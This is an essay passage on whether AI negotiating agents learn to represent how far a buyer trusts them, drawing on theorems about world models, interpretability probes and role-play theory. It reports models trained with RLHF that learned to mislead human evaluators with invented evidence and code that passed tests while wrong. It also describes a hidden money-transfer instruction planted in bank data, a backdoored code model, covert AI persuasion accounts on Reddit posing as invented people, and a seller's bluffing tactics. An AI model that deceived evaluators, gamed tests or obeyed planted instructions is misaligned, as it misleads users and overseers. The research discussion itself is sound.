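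## Does training for success produce a credibility model unasked?

A designer could program the van seller to keep a running estimate of how the dealers see it. Companies that build language models mostly train a model to predict text and then reward it for good results instead. One argument is that the estimate will appear anyway, because an agent can't succeed reliably without modelling the things its success depends on, and a bargainer's success depends partly on its counterpart's opinion of it.

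### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby gave the best-known version of this argument in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They considered a regulator, such as an airport control tower, that responds to events to keep the outcome steady. They measured steadiness by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes vary more. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds the same way to a given state of the system.

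The best regulators are those whose outcomes vary least. If a regulator responds to the same state in different ways, with different outcomes, it could make its outcomes less varied by favouring the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so it isn't one of the best. In one of the best regulators, all the responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can drop all but one of them. Conant and Ashby call the resulting list of states and responses a model of the system.

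A van seller that wants every sale to end at $7,000 might have a list with two entries: state the price to a trusting buyer, and show documents to a doubtful one. But if stating the price works on everyone, the list has the same entry for every buyer and still counts as a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that a needlessly complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model.

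Later work on the theorem does not support using it for this purpose. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator, but the model may be trivial and is partly an observer's way of describing the regulator. Neither the original theorem nor this version implies that the seller contains anything about the buyer's opinion.

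### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, such as "reach A and then B, or else reach C". For every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

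From such an agent's choices alone, a researcher can estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that showing documents to a doubtful buyer restores her trust with probability 0.7. The researcher asks the agent to commit with its first action to one of two outcomes over ten such attempts: trust returns at most k times, or more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. When k is 6, "more than six" is likelier (65%), and when k is 7, "at most seven" is likelier (62%). The agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when k reaches 7, and the researcher estimates the probability as 7/10. If the true probability were 0.3, the agent would switch when k reached 3.

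With P at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for an agent that can handle 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for one that can handle 101. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, however, Richens and colleagues prove that even the best agent's choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. A seller that cares only about the buyer's next reply may show documents instead of repeating its claim. We can infer from that choice that documents work better, but not how well either option works.

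If trust is part of the environment, a seller that could reliably achieve many multi-step goals would have to encode how its actions change trust. One such goal might be to win back a buyer's confidence, sell her a van, and then sell another to her sister. A seller whose only goal was to get a yes to its current offer wouldn't need to encode this.

Even for the more capable seller, "encode" means only that a researcher could work out the probabilities from its policy. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show the agent uses these probabilities to plan. Similarly, a researcher could infer an opponent's beliefs from the finished poker tables, though the tables don't contain them. A credibility model has to meet the stronger requirement that the agent updates and consults it.

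### When the agent can't see trust

The seller also can't see the buyer's trust directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only signs of the true state and may act at random, but the goals must still refer to the true state. For the theorem to apply, the seller would have to be good at gaining the buyer's trust, even if it couldn't tell when it had succeeded. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Training for profit is closer to this case, because it rewards only the agreed price.

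The extended proof also allows unlimited time. Its best policy makes one considered choice and then acts at random until the required events have occurred. Cifuentes warns that penalising delay might make the result false, and buyers don't wait forever. The proof also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. Lost trust would violate this assumption if it can't be regained, which is the case for Kreps and Wilson's monopolist once it gives way.

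Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, approaches the problem through memory. Suppose two conversations end with the buyer writing "Let me think about it", but in one she had caught the seller lying an hour earlier. If the seller mentions another offer, she will raise her bid with probability 80% in the conversation without the lie and 20% in the other. Deciding whether to mention the offer is like betting on her response. A seller whose memory is the same in both cases will win half of these bets on average, however it bets, while one that remembers whether she caught it lying can win 80%.

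Nayebi proves a general version of this. The closer an agent's average results are to the best possible, the less often its memory can fail to distinguish histories that call for opposite, confident bets. The result applies to hidden states and doesn't require the agent to be nearly perfect at every goal.

The seller could still remember that it was caught lying rather than that the buyer doubts it. But another of Nayebi's results makes the two harder to separate. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers more than the bets require, their memories must group histories in the same way. Suppose one buyer caught the seller lying, another heard a false rumour about it, and both now doubt its claims equally. If the right bets depended only on how credible the seller seemed, its memory would have to put both buyers in the same group, which would come close to a credibility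 model. However, real agents can remember more than they need, and a buyer's response also depends on other things, such as her budget.

Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to make a profit had a single goal and at most six rounds to achieve it, so these theorems imply little about them. A general language model has had broader training, because it learned to predict text before anyone rewarded it for selling, and that text includes many conversations in which one person stops believing another.

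### Learning to seem right

According to a rival account, training rewards whatever wins approval, so the agent learns effective habits without learning to estimate what anyone thinks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models, now several generations old, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

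| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scorer trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% before training, 65.1% after |
| Questions, scorer trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs were hardly more accurate after training. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

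This training gave the models little reason to track anyone's opinion. In the programming task, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, so there was no evaluator whose trust could rise or fall. In the question task, an automatic scorer graded each answer separately, so earlier answers did not affect the scores of later ones. This resembles the case of immediate goals, for which Richens and colleagues found that an agent needs no model. The habits the models learned in training still worked on people afterward.

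Wen and colleagues also tested the programming model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Researchers had trained another model to write flawed code after a hidden trigger, and the same method had detected almost perfectly when that model was doing so. On the programming model, it did no better than chance. This result fits the habits account but supports it only weakly, because the probe tested for signs of planted deception and not for a representation of the evaluator.

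Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model for profit, and it simply learned to make more extreme offers, which suggests the same conclusion. But a model could have learned from text to represent readers' doubts and not used that ability in such narrow training.

### What researchers have found inside models

Training on prediction alone can produce representations of other agents. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next output in sequences produced by two simple automata. Each automaton has a hidden state and responds to the other's outputs. The transformer receives only the outputs.

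A probe recovered almost exactly what an ideal observer would believe about each automaton's hidden state (R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is perfect). The transformer kept the two sets of beliefs in separate parts of its activations. If each automaton has three hidden states and one automaton has two possible outputs, tracking them separately takes seven numbers, compared with 17 to track them jointly. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one automaton with the belief from a different sequence. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, so the transformer was using these representations.

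By the same logic, a network trained to predict haggling might track how far the buyer trusts the seller, if that helps it predict what the buyer does. But these transformers only processed sequences and made predictions, while an AI seller would also have to use its estimate of the buyer's trust to choose its own moves.

Language models also have some of the mechanisms needed to represent second-order beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) finds that in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the activations that control answers about what someone believes also control answers about what someone believes another person believes, across 90% of their range. The model seems to reuse one mechanism for both. A model acting as a seller could in principle use this mechanism to represent "the buyer thinks I am lying", but the experiment did not test beliefs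 about the model itself.

The closest work on persuasion is *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), which used probes on a small Llama model as it read persuasive conversations. The probes estimated the listener's personality, whether the persuasion was working, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. In one conversation between people about donating to charity, the estimated success fell sharply when the listener refused. It rose again when she wished the persuader a nice day, so the estimate partly reflected politeness rather than agreement.

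The Llama model was processing other people's conversations, not trying to persuade anyone. None of the probes measured what the listener thought of the persuader, since a persuader's appeal to credibility doesn't show whether the listener believed it.

Other studies have looked for representations of trust inside models. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) reports that probes can partly recover trustworthiness from the activations of three models. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) compares a model's representation of the concept of trust with psychologists' theories. But a model can represent the concept without tracking whether a particular buyer trusts the model.

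Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, studied the reverse relationship, how far an assistant trusts its user. They built 2,000 conversations, each with two helpful replies, only one of which relied on a claim by the user that the assistant couldn't check. They used these conversations to learn adjustments to the activations of six models that made the models more or less trusting. In one test, a message hidden in a list of bank transactions told the assistant to send money to a stranger. The assistant sent the money when its trust was turned up, but ignored the message and finished the user's task when its trust was turned down.

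Searches of recent preprints found no study that tests whether an AI model internally represents how much its counterpart trusts it. The searches didn't cover everything published on negotiating agents, so such a study may exist. Evidence from inside AI models so far shows that they can represent several parts of a credibility model, but not that any of them combines those parts into one.

### An experiment that could decide

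An experimenter could reverse Lasnier and colleagues' method, using two language models as buyer and seller. The experimenter would first need to measure the buyer's trust. Behaviour is a better measure than a questionnaire, which predicted persuasion poorly in the experiments by Buyl and colleagues. At each point in the negotiation, the experimenter could make a copy of the buyer that the seller never sees, give the copy a claim it can't check, and measure how much it raises its bid.

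The experimenter could then train a probe to predict this measure from the seller's activations. It should do better than a similar classifier that sees only the words and prices, and it should work in four kinds of negotiation:

| | Buyer trusts the seller | Buyer doubts the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has lied | She didn't notice | She caught the lie |
| Seller has been honest | She has no reason for doubt | She mentions a false rumour |

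If the seller keeps only a record of its own lies, the probe will separate the rows. If it has a credibility model, the probe should separate the columns, even among negotiations that end with the same message from the buyer.

Next, the experimenter would copy the activations that represent trust from one negotiation into another, as Ehrlich and colleagues did, without changing the text. A seller made to represent a trusting buyer as doubtful should provide documents, stop mentioning rival offers it can't prove and perhaps offer a warranty. It should also predict that the buyer will question its next claim. If the intervention changed only one familiar phrase, it would probably have triggered a habit.

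The intervention might also make the seller more cautious in general. To check, the experimenter could include a mechanic whose report on the van the buyer already trusts. A seller that represents the buyer's doubt about it should rely more on the mechanic's report, while a generally cautious seller might hedge about the report too. Changes of the same size in random directions should not have a similar effect, and the seller should still do arithmetic correctly after the intervention.

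The experimenter could find out where the representation came from by running the whole test on one model at three stages: before any training for profit, after training on single sales, and after training on repeated sales to buyers who remember. If the representation already guides tactics at the first stage, learning to predict text was enough to produce it. If it guides them only at the third stage, the need to protect future sales probably produced it.

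A negative result would be harder to interpret. A simple probe can miss information that a network stores in a complicated way, and Ehrlich and colleagues couldn't steer every system they tried. The habits account would gain real support only if several methods found no credibility model in a seller that handled all four kinds of negotiation well.

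## Is a model of one's credibility a model of oneself?

Even if the experiment finds a credibility model in the seller, people could disagree about whether the seller has a model of itself.

According to what could be called the buyer view, the credibility model is only about the buyer. "She doubts the seller" describes her mind, just as "she can spend $8,000" describes her budget. A mechanic listening to the conversation could also model her doubt.

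On the link view, the agent also represents a little about itself, because it has to link the doubted speaker to its own choice of what that speaker says next. The mechanic, who can notice her doubt and do nothing, doesn't need this link.

On the comparison view, this is still not enough for a self-model. The agent also needs its own estimate of how honest and able it is, so that it can compare that estimate with the buyer's. How long it keeps the buyer's opinion makes no difference, because even a lasting self-image could be just a list of what buyers think.

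### A buyer who underrates the seller

The three views differ when the buyer is wrong about the agent's accuracy. Suppose the agent tells her that the rust in the inspection photos is only on the surface. She assumes that AI agents get this right half the time. Deep rust would cost her $2,000 to repair, so she takes $1,000 off her bid. In fact, mechanics have confirmed 38 of the agent's last 40 such readings, or 95%. If she knew that, she would take off only $100.

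The agent could show her this record, but she may not believe figures that the agent supplies. It could instead pay a mechanic $200 to inspect the van and report to both sides. If the mechanic confirms the reading, she raises her bid by $1,000. If the mechanic finds deep rust, she lowers it by another $1,000. For an agent whose readings are right with probability a, the average gain is

1000a − 1000(1 − a) − 200 = 2000a − 1200

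The mechanic is therefore worth hiring only if a is above 0.6. On average, an agent that is right 95% of the time gains $700 from the hire, while one that is right half the time loses $200 because her low opinion of it was accurate.

The buyer thinks and writes the same things in both cases, so the agent can't work out whether she is wrong from even a perfect representation of her opinion. It also needs to know something about its own accuracy, which favours the comparison view. But it could act well without that knowledge, because training could teach it to hire a mechanic whenever a buyer doubts its judgement of rust. This rule works as long as its judgements stay accurate. An explicit estimate of its accuracy becomes useful when that accuracy varies, for example if the agent is good at judging rust and bad at judging gearboxes.

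An agent can know the buyer's opinion and each source's record exactly, and still choose badly because it doesn't know which messages are its own. In that case, someone who holds the buyer view can't reply that "right 38 times out of 40" is just a fact about a source of rust readings, like a mechanic's record. Suppose Daniel, who owns the van, and the agent both write to the buyer from an account called "Seller", and she answers that whoever wrote about the rust has no idea. The agent can offer its own reading if Daniel wrote that message, but if the agent wrote it, another message from the agent will carry little weight.

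In an ordinary chat with one buyer and one seller, the agent never has to work out which speaker it is, because the software ensures that every message labelled "seller" comes from the agent. A thermostat likewise controls the room it hangs in without representing which room that is. The link view therefore describes the shared account well, but in the ordinary chat the link may exist only in how the software is set up.

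An agent that knows the buyer is wrong about it must still decide whether to correct her. A buyer who thinks the agent is inept may talk carelessly about her budget, much as the target in Bils and colleagues' model relaxes around a spy who seems ignorant. The comparison also works only if the agent forms its two estimates separately. If it inferred the buyer's opinion from its opinion of itself, as Kenny and DePaulo argue people mostly do, it would rarely find a difference, even when the buyer was badly mistaken.

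### Selling for someone else

The van belongs to Daniel, not to the agent. When the buyer says she doesn't trust "the seller", she may mean Daniel, the agent, the company named above the chat, or "Tom", the friendly persona the company gave the agent. If Daniel lied about the gearbox being new and the agent repeated the claim in good faith, the agent was honest. But if it compared her doubt only with its own honesty, it would wrongly conclude that she was mistaken.

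The best move also depends on who bears the cost. The earlier bluff, which gained $500 and risked $800 on the next sale, paid if the chance of discovery was below 69%. Daniel has only one van to sell, so losing the buyer's trust afterwards costs him nothing. But suppose discovery costs the company $800 on each of ten later sales. If the company values those dollars at 90 cents each, it stands to lose $7,200. Even if it kept the whole $500, it should want the agent to bluff only when the chance of discovery is below about 7%. The agent therefore needs to know whose losses to count before it can use even an accurate estimate of what the buyer thinks to choose a move.

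Clients may also ask an agent to use tactics that they would hesitate to use themselves. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked 741 people to imagine negotiating over something important, such as a car or a house. Some imagined negotiating in person, and others imagined programming an agent to negotiate for them. Participants rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). One tactic was exaggerating the appeal of one's alternatives, which includes the van seller's phantom offer.

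Average approval of deceptive tactics was 4.17 among people who imagined programming an agent and 3.86 among those who imagined negotiating themselves. The difference came mainly from people with little negotiating experience, since experienced negotiators accepted deception about equally either way. The measure combined lying with withholding information and tactical displays of anger or disappointment, so it doesn't show how willing people are to have an agent lie. In a follow-up with 173 people, the averages were 4.00 and 3.74, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

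An earlier study by de Melo and colleagues found that people treated others more fairly when they acted through an agent. Its participants specified how the agent should respond to every possible offer. Mell and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to excuse a tactic stated in general terms. If so, a client who ticks a "negotiate aggressively" box may authorise more deception than one who has to approve each message.

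In a third study, 190 people chose their agent's tactics, negotiated for ten minutes against what they thought was another participant's agent, and then chose again. Approval of deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among those who faced a fair opponent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who faced a tough one. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.02). The tough opponents demanded nearly everything at the start but never lied. Whether the opponent was polite or rude made no reliable difference.

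These results complicate the comparison view, because an agent's honesty may depend on instructions that a client can change. An agent that stored the conclusion "I am honest" while working for earlier clients could now be wrong about itself. To judge whether a buyer's distrust was fair, it would have to consider its current instructions.

### Playing the seller

Unlike Daniel, who is a real person, "Tom" exists only in the company's instructions to the model and in the messages the model writes. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain such characters in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A language model continues text, so when the text begins with a description of a helpful expert, the model produces what such an expert would plausibly say. They distinguish the characters from the system that generates the words, which they call the simulator. In their view, there is no authentic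 voice behind the characters, and a conversation with the system is "role-play all the way down".

The game of twenty questions illustrates this. A person who agrees to think of an object normally picks one and keeps to it, but a language model may pick nothing and just give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits the answers just as well.

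A researcher could test Tom's opinion of himself in the same way, by asking how often he misreads rust and generating the answer many times. If the answers ranged from "never" to "one time in three", the agent would have no settled estimate to compare with the buyer's. Consistent answers would be better evidence that it has a settled estimate, though it might just be repeating a stock phrase.

Shanahan and colleagues also describe a model playing a dishonest car dealer. To stay believable, the dealer has to lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. The system therefore needs to respond differently depending on what each buyer knows, but the dishonesty a buyer might discover belongs to the dealer, a character the system could drop in the next conversation.

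Competence is harder to separate from the system. Shanahan and colleagues note that the simulator can do at least everything its characters can do. Tom therefore can't read rust better than the system that plays him, whatever experience his biography gives him. If the buyer thinks Tom is incompetent, the agent could cite the 38 correct readings out of 40 or Tom's twenty years in a garage, and either might raise her bid. Only the readings are real, so to correct her honestly, the agent must distinguish its own record from Tom's.

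Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further by reward. They say it is unclear how well their account fits models with that further training, in which the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. Companies now train most models they sell to behave as one consistent assistant, and such a model might have a more stable view of its abilities than a base model does. Shanahan and colleagues also warn that role-play can do real damage, since a buyer who sends money to a fictional dealer still loses it.

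### Invented people on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which the accounts posed as invented characters, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man criticising the Black Lives Matter movement, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

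The researchers' unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 1,061 posts, but they analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted. Comments written from the post alone earned a delta 17% of the time. When the models also received guesses about the poster, such as age, ethnicity and politics, the rate was 18%. Comments from a model trained further on successful earlier comments earned one 9% of the time. The rate for ordinary users was about 3%.

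These figures don't show how much the invented identities helped, because the researchers didn't compare otherwise similar comments with and without them. The comparison with ordinary users is also loosely controlled, because the system wrote 16 drafts for each post and another model chose the best, while people could choose which posts to answer and write a single quick comment. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of 1,532 of the comments, observes that researchers have rarely isolated how AI systems use identity to establish authority in live conversation.

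The experiment is also disputed on ethical grounds. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum's moderators complained to the university that the researchers had manipulated users without asking them. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but defended the study as socially important and said they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The university formally warned the principal investigator, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that the results should not be suppressed.

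404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* also reports that the university's ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers later decided not to publish, Reddit banned the accounts, and the university began an investigation.

A reader who trusted the shelter worker had formed an opinion of someone who didn't exist. The accounts accumulated more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, but could no longer use it once Reddit banned them. The damage to trust could last longer and affect real people. A genuine shelter worker who posts on the forum now may have to persuade readers that she isn't a bot. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people test whether they are talking to an AI, lists a Reddit thread by a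 dating-app user whose match mistook them for a bot and stopped replying.

The system may have represented none of this. In the procedure that *Can AI Change Your View?* describes, the models that wrote the comments received the post and sometimes a profile of its author, but no estimate of what that author thought of the account. The researchers also misled the model that guessed users' characteristics. Its instructions, as 404 Media printed them, stated that those users had given informed consent. If that model had compared its conduct with its own standards of honesty, it would have started from a false premise.

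### Keeping the characters apart

Playing a character seems to involve some self-representation, even though the credibility belongs to someone else. A system that plays both the shelter worker and the abuse survivor in one discussion has to keep track of which of them said what, and keep both distinct from the readers who answer them. Otherwise, the shelter worker may claim the survivor's past.

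Language models seem able to represent different beliefs separately. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that simple probes could read different agents' beliefs from a model's activations, including when those beliefs conflicted with the model's own. The small transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues trained also kept their beliefs about two automata separate. Neither study tested whether a model represents its own honesty or skill.

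A system can keep speakers distinct without representing any of them as itself. A novelist does this with characters, and a model does it when predicting a conversation between two strangers. To satisfy the link view, the system must also represent which speaker's next line it is choosing. On Reddit, the account name, which is outside the model, could determine this. The procedure in *Can AI Change Your View?* doesn't list an account's earlier comments among the models' inputs, so the models may not have had access to the identity they had claimed the day before.

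### Consciousness

An agent could satisfy even the comparison view without giving anyone a reason to think it conscious. A short program could read its public rating, count how many of its rust readings mechanics had confirmed, and hire a mechanic whenever that count was higher than the rating. It would then be comparing others' opinion of it with its own record, as the comparison view requires. The absence of such tracking also wouldn't show that a system has no experiences. A newborn baby keeps no estimate of its credibility, but few people would conclude that it feels nothing.

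An agent's statements about its credibility don't settle the matter either. Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is a conscious being behind a chatbot's use of "I", but they base this on how language models learn to imitate human dialogue, not on whether those models track anyone's trust. In human dialogue, many speakers notice that someone doubts them and say that it hurts. A model could learn to say the same thing because it fits the conversation, whether or not it also used an estimate of the buyer's doubt to decide when to say it.
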